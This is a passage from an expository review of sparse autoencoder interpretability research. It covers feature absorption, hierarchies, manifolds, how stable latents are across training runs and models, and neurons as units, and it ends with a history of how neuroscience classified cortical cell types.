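$$s_{ai}(p,c)=P(A_p=1\mid A_c=1)$$

Here $A$ is 1 if the latent fires on an image and 0 if it doesn't. If "tennis racket" fires on 100 images and "tennis" fires on 60 of them, the score is 60/100 = 0.60. If "tennis" is the parent of "tennis racket", the other 40 images are cases of absorption.

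Conditional correlation compares the strength of the parent, $a_p$, with that of its strongest child, using only images on which at least one child fires:

$$s_{cc}(p)=\rho\left(a_p(x),\ \max_{c} a_c(x)\right)$$

The rank correlation $\rho$ is 1 if both strengths put the images in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. Suppose the strongest child has strengths of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four images, and the parent has 8, 7, 6 and 5 on the same images. The parent always fires and is always stronger, so implication and dominance are perfect, but the correlation is −1. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption because the parent fades as the child gets stronger, whereas in hard absorption the parent switches off.

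They compared six SAE designs, each with about 6,100 latents, on three image models. Only one design specifies which latents are parents. For the others, they counted one latent as the parent of another if at least 90% of the second latent's total activation came from images on which the first also fired. High implication scores are therefore largely built into the method, so the other scores are more informative. The table gives results for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

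| Design | Latents in the hierarchy | At the third level or deeper | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE | 2,120 | 80 | Sensible groups, but inconsistent strengths |
| Groups with different sparsity penalties | 974 | 3 | No better than the plain SAE |
| Nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 | Less absorption, but parents are hardly more general than children |
| Nested sparsity levels | 3,341 | 1,147 | Parents and children fire together more often |
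| Step-by-step reconstruction | 0 | 0 | Related latents rarely fire together |
| Explicit two-level tree | 6,137 | 0 | Consistent firing, but little meaning in the children |

Nested sparsity levels gave by far the deepest hierarchy. But about 1,700 of its latents fired together with a sibling on more than half of the images on which either fired, so some of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

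Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed the explicit tree in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*. Each general latent has its own small SAE, whose latents can fire only when the general one does. In Gemma 2 2B, this design reconstructed activations better than a flat SAE and produced a latent for marriage with "divorce" and "engagement" below it. On images, Grandien and colleagues found that many children had no coherent meaning and that their measure usually rated them as more general than their parents. These results don't refute those of Muchane and colleagues, who worked with text. The design guarantees that a parent fires whenever one of its children does, but not that their meanings are related. TaxoSAE avoids this problem by using labelled examples, but only for the few latents that it names.

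Both kinds of absorption damaged the hierarchies. The nested designs reduced hard absorption but still had soft absorption. Every design with a hierarchy had a positive average correlation, but each also had many parents with a negative correlation. Grandien and colleagues suggest that an SAE with consistent activations may be more useful than a sparser one without them. This fits Peng and colleagues' finding that loosening the limit on active latents removed the dip.

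Even a good hierarchy of latents may not be a tree, in which each category has only one parent. In the graph for nested sparsity levels, 6,170 links lead to the 2,970 latents below the top level, an average of about two parents each, compared with about one and a half for the plain SAE. Bricken and colleagues had already noticed that latents can merge as well as split when a dictionary grows.

The groups can also differ from those a person would choose. One latent for "pool" in CLIP has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables below it, probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for several of them. Someone classifying the contents of photographs would separate these, but the category seems right as an account of how CLIP groups its inputs.

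### Features that vary continuously

Splitting and absorption are easiest to describe when a feature is either present or absent and has a single direction. Some features, such as the time of year, vary continuously instead. A model could represent the time of year as a circle, with 31 December next to 1 January. Such a curve or surface is called a manifold.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) found that current SAEs tend to cover a manifold with many latents, each active in a small region. The manifold's shape is visible only when those latents are viewed as a group. SAEs of different designs also divided the same manifold differently.

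A simplified case shows why the divisions are partly arbitrary. Suppose the time of year is a circle of radius one, $n$ latents point to evenly spaced positions on it, and only one fires at a time. The reconstruction is worst halfway between two latents, where the squared error is $\sin^2(180^\circ/n)$, or 0.50 for four latents, 0.07 for twelve and 0.02 for 24. Four latents might look like seasons and twelve like months, but the error falls smoothly as latents are added, and no number is correct. Moving all twelve latents forward by two weeks gives the same worst-case error, although each would then straddle two months.

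Peng and colleagues argue that manifolds are compatible with atomic features. Features that often occur together can trace a curve even if their directions are unrelated, and small sets of latents in their dictionaries recovered the manifolds for dates and colours. This could explain how manifolds arise, but it doesn't provide natural boundaries between categories. A closed taxonomy could instead have one category for the whole manifold, such as "time of year", and record each latent's position on it as a number.

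### Does free text avoid the problem?

Free text has no fixed level of detail. A description can be as specific as "arch bridges" or "dates in early March" without anyone first adding those categories to a list. It can even record absorption, as in "words that start with S, except 'short'".

In practice, the explainer rarely has the evidence to write such a description, because the activating passages it is given don't contain the missing words. For the latent that Chanin and colleagues studied, the explainer would probably write "words that start with S". A detection test with random passages could easily miss the mistake, because few of the passages would contain an absorbed word. Chanin and colleagues found the gap by measuring recall directly, which they could do because they had a fixed concept and knew every word that belonged to it.

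A description can also be too vague without anyone noticing. Bricken and colleagues found a base64 latent that split into three. One responds mostly to letters and another to digits. The third had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responds to those that contain ordinary text. "Base64 strings" accurately describes all three latents, so it would hide the split.

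The opposite error is a description that is too narrow. If the strongest passages for the latent for expired documents all happen to mention passports, the explainer may write "expired passports". Someone who compares that description with the one for the corresponding latent in a smaller dictionary may conclude that the feature has split, when only the wording has changed. A closed list makes some of these problems easier to spot. It's easy to notice when two latents share the label "bridge", but the open-ended descriptions "bridges" and "stone arches over water" seem to refer to different features whether or not the latents differ.

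Hard test passages can show that a description is too narrow or too vague. If a latent labelled "expired passports" also fires on expired certificates, its description is too narrow. This result applies only to the dictionary tested, because a latent with a very similar direction in a larger dictionary may not fire on the certificates.

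## Do the same features return in another run or another model?

A shared list of features is useful only if the same features appear in other runs or models. If a new SAE has different latents, someone has to label them from scratch, and a change in the number of latents in a category may be due to the SAE's training run rather than the model.

SAE training starts from random weights, and a number called the seed determines which ones. The simplest test of stability is to train two SAEs on the same activations with different seeds and look for each latent's counterpart in the other SAE.

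### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each latent in one run with a unique latent in the other, choosing the pairs to maximize their total similarity. They did this once by encoder direction, which governs when a latent fires, and once by decoder direction, which the latent adds to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each pairing.

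Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for one layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their latents. Two dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35% of the latents in a given run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each other run, only $0.58^8$, or 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to return.

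Some of the latents without a counterpart are interpretable. One was described as "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations" and had a detection score of 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and was described as relating to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose chose this example as an illustration, and latents found in more runs had better descriptions on average. Still, a catalogue based on one run would omit some features that people can easily understand.

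### How often does each latent return?

The researchers behind *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* estimated this chance for individual latents. They trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents of which the 64 strongest stay active on each token. They took one run as the anchor and compared its latents with those of the other 95. A latent $i$ reappears in run $k$ if any decoder direction there has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. Its reappearance probability is the share of runs in which this happens:

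$$\hat p_i=\frac{1}{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_j \cos\!\left(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}^{(k)}_j\right)\ge 0.7\right]$$

A match at a cosine of 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence, because GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, where the closest of 16,384 random directions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with a given latent. Two matching latents can still differ noticeably, since a cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees.

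The researchers call a latent stable if its probability is at least 0.95, meaning it returns in at least 91 of 95 comparison runs, and unstable if its probability is at most 0.05, meaning it returns in at most 4. About half of the latents were stable and just under 10% were unstable. The mean probability was about 0.75, which implies that the remaining latents, roughly two-fifths of the dictionary, returned in about 60% of runs on average.

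Paulo and Belrose's 30% should be compared with the mean, because averaging $\hat p_i$ over all latents gives the share that two runs have in common on average. The gap between 75% and 30% is large, but the two studies examined different models and layers, and the Llama dictionary was eight times as large. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match, which can only lower the count. They required each latent's partner to be unique as well, but this probably matters little, since both studies found that dropping this requirement hardly changed the matches.

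Dictionary size alone doesn't explain the gap, because its effect varies. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the unstable share rose from 6% to 47% as the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 65,536 latents. In an early layer of GPT-2, it fell from 22% to 9%. No single percentage describes the stability of SAEs in general. Both studies also trained every run on the same data in the same order, so features may look more stable than they would if the order varied too.

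### What the unstable latents do

Unstable latents fire on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To compare their importance fairly, the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still changed the reconstruction only slightly and had a modest effect on GPT-2's next-token predictions, while removing the stable ones did much more damage.

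Stable and unstable latents also differ in their descriptions. Among descriptions with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. For "phrase", the figures were 4.1% and 32.0%. A typical unstable latent fires on words that begin with "Tor", and a typical stable one on "no longer" and similar expressions. Given 100 labelled descriptions, GPT-5 classified 100 new ones as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy.

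An unstable latent may still belong to a larger structure that recurs. For example, if several features lie in one plane within activation space, two SAEs can cover that same plane with different directions. The time of year posed a similar problem in the previous section, because twelve latents could divide the circle at many equally good points.

The researchers produced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 features independent directions and confined another 20 to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but latents for the other 20 reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

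In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accounted well for the unstable latents of other runs. Measured by effective rank, the unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80% to 81% for an equal number of stable latents. That is still 450 to 500 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane, so the artificial data show that the mechanism is possible, but not that it accounts for every unstable latent.

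Stability can also distinguish a trained network from a random one when description scores do not. In SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, feature descriptions could still score highly, as Heap and colleagues had found with other models, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

### Predicting stability from one run

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable latents takes a lot of compute. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to identify them from a single run. They trained three SAEs of 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M and called a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs. This is a looser standard than 91 runs out of 95, because a latent with a reappearance probability of 0.8 would meet it 64% of the time.

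The best single predictor of stability tested was neighbour crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, crowding ranked the stable one higher 82% of the time, compared with 61% for firing frequency. Six such statistics together reached 87%.

Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite. They thought that an SAE could learn any of many similar directions in a crowded region, while every run would have to learn an isolated one. Latents in crowded regions might match too easily, because some direction is always nearby, so they also compared activations on the same text. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the second-best match had a correlation of 0.03 or less. Most matches therefore had the same activation pattern as well as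 a similar direction.

### Can training make latents more stable?

The design of the SAE strongly affects whether the same features return. The table gives results from *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* for GPT-2 SAEs with 16,384 latents.

| Design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on strength, as in the first section | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
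| Only the strongest 32 stay active | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| Only the strongest 64 stay active | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| One dictionary trained at several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| A learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The oldest design is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least well. Allowing more active latents improves the reconstruction and lowers stability. In an extreme case reported by Lim and colleagues, only 3.4% of latents were stable when 256 could be active. Most of the latents in that dictionary never fired, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. This tradeoff is awkward for anyone building a taxonomy, because Peng and colleagues found that allowing more active latents repaired the gaps left by splitting. Longer training helps only up to a point. After training on ten billion tokens, about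 8% of latents in the main GPT-2 setting were still unstable.

Another approach is to combine runs. The GPT-2 researchers pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its descriptions had a slightly higher average score (0.850 against 0.818). But this method requires several training runs, and some latents became less reproducible during the final training, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

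*Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) changes how a single SAE is trained instead. It requires the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder directions to equal 1, so an input equal to the latent's decoder direction activates it with a strength of 1 before any offset. In an ordinary SAE, this product is near zero for many latents. For SAEs with 65,000 latents trained on Gemma 2 2B, the constraint made the dictionaries from different runs more similar throughout training.

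Brzozowski and Chung also question the stability of archetypal SAEs, an earlier design that ties each latent to examples from the training data. They attribute that stability to the runs starting from the same initial directions. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about work that matched latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, because all the SAEs had the same seed. A convincing test has to vary the starting point, because SAEs that start the same way may already agree before training.

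### The same latent in a longer phrase

A latent can also be unreliable within one finished dictionary. Bolik and colleagues recorded which latents were active on a noun in a short sentence, such as "This is a shovel", and then added adjectives one at a time. Between 20% and 60% of the original latents typically dropped out, and the share grew with each adjective. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should have activated latents for "yellow" without turning off those for "shovel". The experiment used 200 sequences of phrases and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

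Some of this loss is unavoidable in designs with a fixed number of active latents, where a new one has to displace an old one, but it also occurred in designs without that limit. Absorption doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because SAEs built to reduce it showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers of a small Gemma model, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model had often represented the property earlier.

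Seed tests can't detect when a label overstates what a latent detects. A latent labeled "shovels" might return in all 95 other runs and still stop firing whenever someone describes the shovel. A test set of bare nouns would not reveal this error either.

### From one model to another

Comparing models requires a different method. Two models may have activations with different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, there is no reason to expect dimension 12 in one to correspond to dimension 12 in the other. The cosine between their latents' directions is therefore meaningless unless researchers first learn a mapping between the two spaces.

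Researchers can run two models on the same text and compare when their latents fire. Suppose a latent for expired passports in one model fires on 100 of 10,000 passages. If a latent in the other model also fires on 100 passages, 80 of them the same, the correlation between the two on-off patterns is 0.80. But if the other model has only a general latent for expired documents, which fires on those 100 passages and 900 more, the correlation is 0.30. A low correlation can therefore make a feature seem missing from the other model when a broader latent covers it.

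The label is a third thing that can recur, and the easiest to match by accident. Two latents described as "legal language" may fire on completely different words. Latents that fire on the same words can also get different labels, because the wording of descriptions varies even for a single latent.

| What returns | How to test it | Why the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A direction | Cosine similarity between latents | It needs a common activation space |
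| An activation pattern | Correlation on the same text | A broader or narrower latent scores poorly |
| A label | Comparison of categories or descriptions | Vague labels match too easily |

According to Lim and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that SAEs have similar feature spaces across models, especially in the middle layers. The similarity is in how whole sets of latents relate to one another, and it can exist even if many individual latents have no counterpart. A similar annotation rate would be even weaker evidence of shared features, because Geneformer and scGPT could have had equal shares of named latents with no features in common.

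Lim and colleagues tested whether a predictor of which latents are stable in one model also works in another. A predictor fitted to Pythia-70M ranked the latents of Pythia-160M almost as well as one fitted to Pythia-160M itself (0.846 against 0.852, where 0.5 is chance). For GPT-2 small, the scores were 0.772 and 0.823, but without rescaling the statistics for the new model, the first was only 0.414, worse than chance. The result suggests that similar conditions make latents reproducible in different models, but it does not show whether the models have the same latents.

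A shared dictionary avoids matching latents afterwards. In a crosscoder, a design that Anthropic researchers introduced in 2024, each latent has one strength $f_i$ and a separate direction $\mathbf{d}_i^m$ for every model $m$. The usual loss adds up the reconstruction errors and the lengths of these directions:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_m\lVert\mathbf{x}^m-\hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\sum_m\lVert\mathbf{d}_i^m\rVert_2\right]$$

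A latent is shared if its directions are long in both models, and specific to the first model if its direction in the second has almost no length. Each shared latent needs only one label for both models.

But the number of shared latents depends partly on the penalty. Suppose both models represent expired passports with a strength of 1 and a direction of length 1. One shared latent adds $2\lambda$ to the penalty, and so do two separate latents, one for each model. The penalty is the same either way, although using fewer latents leaves room for other features. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the shared latent would add only $1.41\lambda$, while the separate latents would still add $2\lambda$ in total. So changing the formula could produce more shared latents from the same two models.

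### Are neurons steadier units?

Neurons are part of the language model, so they don't depend on an SAE's seed. Anyone who downloads the same model finds the same neurons in the same places, so a label for one neuron keeps referring to that neuron. Researchers gave up this advantage because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several studies from 2026 argue that this problem is smaller than it seemed.

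Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons in a model's feedforward layers are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata stresses that these figures depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations the audit includes.

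In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the part of the network they studied raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron, although using random passages as the alternatives made the task easier. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons combine unrelated concepts.

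The pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objects that the sparsity figure comes from one model. The researcher measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to keep its loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token rises about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore take many more labels in a larger model, even if its neurons are individually easy to label.

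The same neuron can also get different labels. Shone and Dunlap note earlier work in which explanations of neurons changed with the collection of texts. They also describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper. Its automated description, which covers only what activates it, doesn't mention John. A label for its output would be simple and apply in both cases. They found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes output labels a promising basis for a catalogue.

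Such a catalogue could also still apply after some changes to the model. In their work on safety applications, Shone and Dunlap report that finetuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, reuses the functions that neurons acquired earlier. If a new model is trained from scratch, its neurons might have similar roles in other positions or divide the work differently. When Cammarata retrained an image model at sizes that varied by a factor of 300, small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had neurons for specific cars. A catalogue of neurons therefore doesn't depend on an SAE's random seed, but its granularity can still depend on the size of the model.

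### Labels that could outlast their latents

If a latent returns in almost every run, a detailed description of it should also fit its counterpart in another run, once researchers have checked that both fire on the same text. About half of the latents in the GPT-2 dictionary would qualify on direction alone. For the unstable latents, a precise label such as "words beginning with Tor" may not fit any latent in the next run, but a broader one such as "beginnings of words" probably would.

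*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* provides some evidence that a kind of feature can recur in another run even when the individual features don't. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one run, then applied it to another run in which hardly any of the same latents had returned. It performed about equally well on both, with an F1 of roughly 0.7. Labelling several runs from the same list and comparing the counts would be an easy way to test whether categories of meaning carry over equally well.

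Even if the counts matched, someone looking for "Tor" might find a latent for it in only one of the runs.

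## How did neuroscience build its lists of cell types?

Neuroscientists have spent more than a century trying to agree on a catalogue of brain cells, and their lists have changed whenever they found a new way to measure a cell. Most of the argument has been about the cerebral cortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. A neuron there has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and an axon, a fibre that carries signals to other cells. Most cortical neurons are excitatory, meaning they make the cells they contact more active. The rest are mainly interneurons, which inhibit nearby cells and whose axons usually stay within the cortex. *Multimodal cortical neuronal cell type classification* (Mao and Staiger, 2024) reports that interneurons make up only 15% to 20% of cortical neurons but vary the most in shape, electrical behaviour and chemistry.

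### Shape

In the 1850s, the available dyes showed little of a neuron besides its cell body, so researchers sorted cortical neurons into pyramidal, granular and spindle-shaped cells (DeFelipe, López-Cruz and colleagues, 2013, *New insights into the classification and nomenclature of cortical GABAergic interneurons*). In 1873, Camillo Golgi described a stain that showed almost the whole cell. He divided neurons into motor cells with long axons and sensory cells with short ones. Santiago Ramón y Cajal kept the division by axon length but rejected the claim that the two groups were motor and sensory. His short-axon cells are roughly what researchers now call interneurons.

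Cajal and later anatomists described several dozen types of cortical cell and named many of them after their appearance. The axon of a chandelier cell ends in short vertical rows of contacts that look like candlesticks. A Martinotti cell sends its axon towards the surface of the cortex, and a large basket cell has curved axon branches that contact the bodies of other neurons. *A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2019) points out that these types mostly came from one investigator's impression of a few cells, and that researchers had no agreed rule for which aspects of shape mattered.

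Cajal, for example, used the name "double bouquet cell" for neurons of different shapes. Some later authors used it for any cell with two opposite tufts of dendrites, and others for cells whose axon forms a long descending bundle like a horse's tail. A cell can have either property without the other.

### Electrical behaviour and chemical markers

In recent decades, researchers added two kinds of measurement that don't require a complete picture of the cell. They can inject current into a neuron and record how it fires. Some interneurons fire rapidly at a steady rate, some slow down, and others fire in bursts. Researchers can also use antibodies to stain every cell that contains a particular protein, and so count the cells of one group in a slice of tissue.

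These measurements partly agree with shape. *Production and organization of neocortical interneurons* gives approximate shares for three groups:

| Chemical marker | Share of interneurons | Typical firing | Typical shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parvalbumin | 40% | Fast | Basket, chandelier |
| Somatostatin | 30% | Not fast | Varied |
| A serotonin receptor (5-HT3A) | 30% | Quickly slowing, or late to start | Double bouquet, neurogliaform and others |

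But parvalbumin doesn't separate basket cells from chandelier cells, and some chandelier cells lack it. DeFelipe and colleagues also describe a weakness in each method. Classifying by shape often requires knowing which part of another neuron the axon contacts. The most useful markers have largely unknown functions, so they are little help in working out what a cell does. Electrical behaviour depends heavily on experimental conditions.

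### The Petilla convention

In 2005, specialists met in Petilla, Spain, to standardise how they described interneurons. They produced a shared vocabulary for shape, electrical behaviour and molecular content. It distinguishes six main firing patterns and five main groups based on molecular markers.

This vocabulary described cells' properties but did not provide a single list of types. Two laboratories could describe a neuron identically and still give it different names, because nobody had settled which properties decided the name. Yuste and colleagues report that most researchers accepted that cell types existed but could not agree on the best basis for classifying them. According to Mao and Staiger, the convention failed to meet expectations, and laboratories kept using one name for cells of different shapes and different names for the same kind of cell.

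### How well do experts agree?

DeFelipe and colleagues measured the disagreement in a 2013 study. They put images of 320 interneurons from six species on a website and asked leading neuroscientists to assign each one to a type. The options were eight named types, "common type" for cells with no distinctive shape, and "other". The neuroscientists also judged five simpler features, such as whether the axon stayed mostly in one layer of the cortex. The aim was a practical scheme, like a gardener's division of plants into trees, shrubs and flowers.

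The original paper counts 42 experts, but *Classification of GABAergic interneurons by leading neuroscientists* (Mihaljević, Benavides-Piccione and colleagues, 2019) counts 48. The 42 experts classified all 320 cells. The 2013 analysis left out the other six, who classified about 150 each on average.

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of experts who give the same answer. On average, it was above 0.7 for each of the five simpler features but below 0.5 for the cell type, and it varied widely between cells. The last column below is calculated from the votes that DeFelipe and colleagues report for three cells.

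| Cell | Votes | Pairs of experts who agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 41 of 42 for Martinotti | 95% |
| 31 | 15 large basket, 12 common basket, 12 common type, 2 arcade | 29% |
| 274 | 14 large basket, 12 common basket, 11 common type, 3 for other options | 27% |

Some agreement happens by chance, so the researchers also used Fleiss' pi, which corrects the observed agreement $P_o$ for the agreement $P_e$ expected from random answers:

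$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

The correction matters most when one answer is very common. One of the simpler features was whether the image showed enough of the cell to classify it, and the experts nearly always said yes. If each expert said yes at random 90% of the time, two of them would agree on $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of cells. An observed agreement of 0.86 would then give a pi of only 0.22. In the study, this feature had the highest observed agreement of the six and the lowest pi.

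After the correction, agreement was highest for chandelier cells, medium or high for Martinotti, horse-tail and neurogliaform cells, and lower for the rest. DeFelipe and colleagues then merged some categories to test whether the categories themselves were causing the disagreement. Combining common type, common basket and large basket raised the corrected agreement, which suggests that the boundaries between these three were unclear. Merging chandelier or Martinotti cells with another type lowered the corrected agreement.

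The experts also meant different things by the same name. DeFelipe and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each expert's answers. When one expert called a cell a common basket cell, there was a 75% chance that they would also say its axon stayed within a narrow column of cortex. For another expert, the chance was 27%. The same two experts' answers followed much more similar patterns for Martinotti cells.

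Some experts disagreed with their own published names for the cells. Mihaljević and colleagues compared old and new labels for four experts and found that 91 of 104 matched, or about 88%. The check was lenient because it covered only four broad types and counted any kind of basket cell as a match for "basket". However, the experts saw only images and basic facts such as species and layer, and they may have had electrical or chemical data when they first named the cells. Ten cells also appeared upside down on the website, which is a serious problem for types defined by the direction of the axon.

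Experts who found none of the listed types suitable could supply their own name, and they supplied 269, of which 251 were different. DeFelipe and colleagues concluded that the gardener's approach was not yet workable. Mihaljević, Bielza and colleagues (2014) responded by keeping the disagreement in the data. In *Multi-dimensional classification of GABAergic interneurons with Bayesian network-modeled label uncertainty*, they trained a program on all the experts' votes instead of only the most common answer. For one cell, 18 of the 42 experts had chosen neurogliaform and 17 common basket, so keeping only the most common answer would have discarded more than half of the votes.

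### From RNA to a tree

Single-cell RNA sequencing let researchers classify cells by thousands of genes instead of a few chemical markers. Almost every cell in an animal has the same genes, but each uses only some of them. A cell copies the genes it is using into RNA, so counting the RNA molecules from each gene gives a numerical profile of the cell. Early experiments profiled a few hundred cells each, while current ones can profile millions.

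A clustering program then groups cells with similar profiles, and researchers check that such groups would not also appear in data with no real structure. Each cluster that passes is a transcriptomic type. Researchers often build a tree by joining the two most similar clusters, then the next most similar, until everything is connected. The table below gives invented average levels of four genes in four clusters. The first gene, GAD67, makes an enzyme that inhibitory neurons need to produce their chemical signal.

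| Cluster | GAD67 | Parvalbumin | Somatostatin | Calretinin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 10 | 0 | 6 | 3 |

Clusters C and D are 3 units apart, so they join first. B is 8.7 units from them on average and joins next, and A joins last at 11.8. The data and the measure of distance determine this order, but researchers choose where to cut the tree. Cutting it at a distance of 10 leaves two groups, which correspond to excitatory and inhibitory cells. A cut at 5 also separates the parvalbumin cells from the somatostatin cells, and a cut at 2 leaves all four clusters. Researchers usually name several such levels, from broad classes through subclasses and supertypes down to types.

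Yuste and colleagues, a group of more than 70 researchers, proposed in 2019 that the field base its taxonomy of cortical cells on RNA. They argued that the method can cover all the cells in a region, doesn't depend on a small set of markers, and allows comparisons between species. The main branches of the resulting trees also made biological sense, separating neurons from other cells, then excitatory from inhibitory neurons, and then inhibitory neurons by the part of the embryonic brain where they formed.

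The proposal lists several limits of its own. A cluster may reflect a temporary state, such as the effect of a disease, rather than a lasting type. A profile taken at one moment does not record the cell's development. Long-range connections may form early in life and leave no trace in the adult cell's RNA.

### Many measurements of one region

The BRAIN Initiative Cell Census Network, a large research consortium, tested how well transcriptomic types agreed with other evidence. Callaway, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex*, combined eleven studies of a region that helps to control movement. They covered mice, marmosets and humans, and the number of types depended on the data:

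| Data | Types, including cells other than neurons | Types of neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, RNA | 116 | 90 |
| Mouse, RNA and chemical changes to DNA and its packaging | – | 56 |
| Mouse, RNA measured in place in the tissue | 95 | 81 |
| Marmoset, RNA | 94 | – |
| Human, RNA | 127 | – |
| All three species combined | 45 | 37 |

These lists conflict less than they appear to. The 56 types in the second row correspond to the 90 in the first at a coarser level, and the types measured in place matched the first row almost perfectly at the level of subclasses. Some of the 45 shared types matched one type in each species, while others matched only groups of types. Callaway and colleagues suggest that the program may have divided some cells too finely or too coarsely, that very similar types are hard to align, or that some species really have more types.

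The comparison also showed why a single marker is a poor basis for a taxonomy that covers several species. Most marker genes for subclasses of excitatory neurons were more specific to one species than shared by all three. Interneurons have the same problem. The older scheme defines about 30% of them by the gene for a serotonin receptor, but Yuste and colleagues point out that human interneurons do not express it.

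To compare RNA with shape and electrical behaviour, the consortium used Patch-seq, which measures all three in the same cell. A researcher attaches a fine glass tube to a living neuron, records its response to current, fills it with a dye that reveals its shape, and extracts its RNA. The team used the method on more than 1,300 mouse neurons and recovered the shape of about half of them. The cells belonged to 77 transcriptomic types.

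A neuron's subclass largely determined its shape and electrical behaviour, but very few of the finer types were uniform in both. One exception was a type of chandelier cell, which experts had also found easiest to recognise by eye. Some other types had different shapes in different layers, and some blended gradually into neighbouring types, which still causes dispute. Connections matched the types least well. In the largest group of excitatory neurons, each type sent axons to several brain regions, and each region received axons from several types.

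RNA could also show that cells were related even when their shapes differed. Humans and some other mammals have very large neurons called Betz cells in the motor cortex. Their RNA matched that of a subclass of mouse neurons, some of which have axons that reach the spinal cord. The primate cells are much larger and fire differently, but Callaway and colleagues concluded that they are versions of the same kind of neuron.

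### Whole-brain atlases

The same approach soon covered an entire mouse brain. Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types in the whole mouse brain*, built a tree from about four million cells:

| Level | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Classes | 34 |
| Subclasses | 338 |
| Supertypes | 1,201 |
| Types | 5,322 |

The researchers adjusted the placement of a small fraction of the types in the tree by hand. They also sorted the classes into seven "neighbourhoods" for closer study. Some neighbourhoods overlap, so they are not a level of the tree. A companion atlas by Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2023), *Molecularly defined and spatially resolved cell atlas of the whole mouse brain*, maps the locations of cell types defined by RNA.

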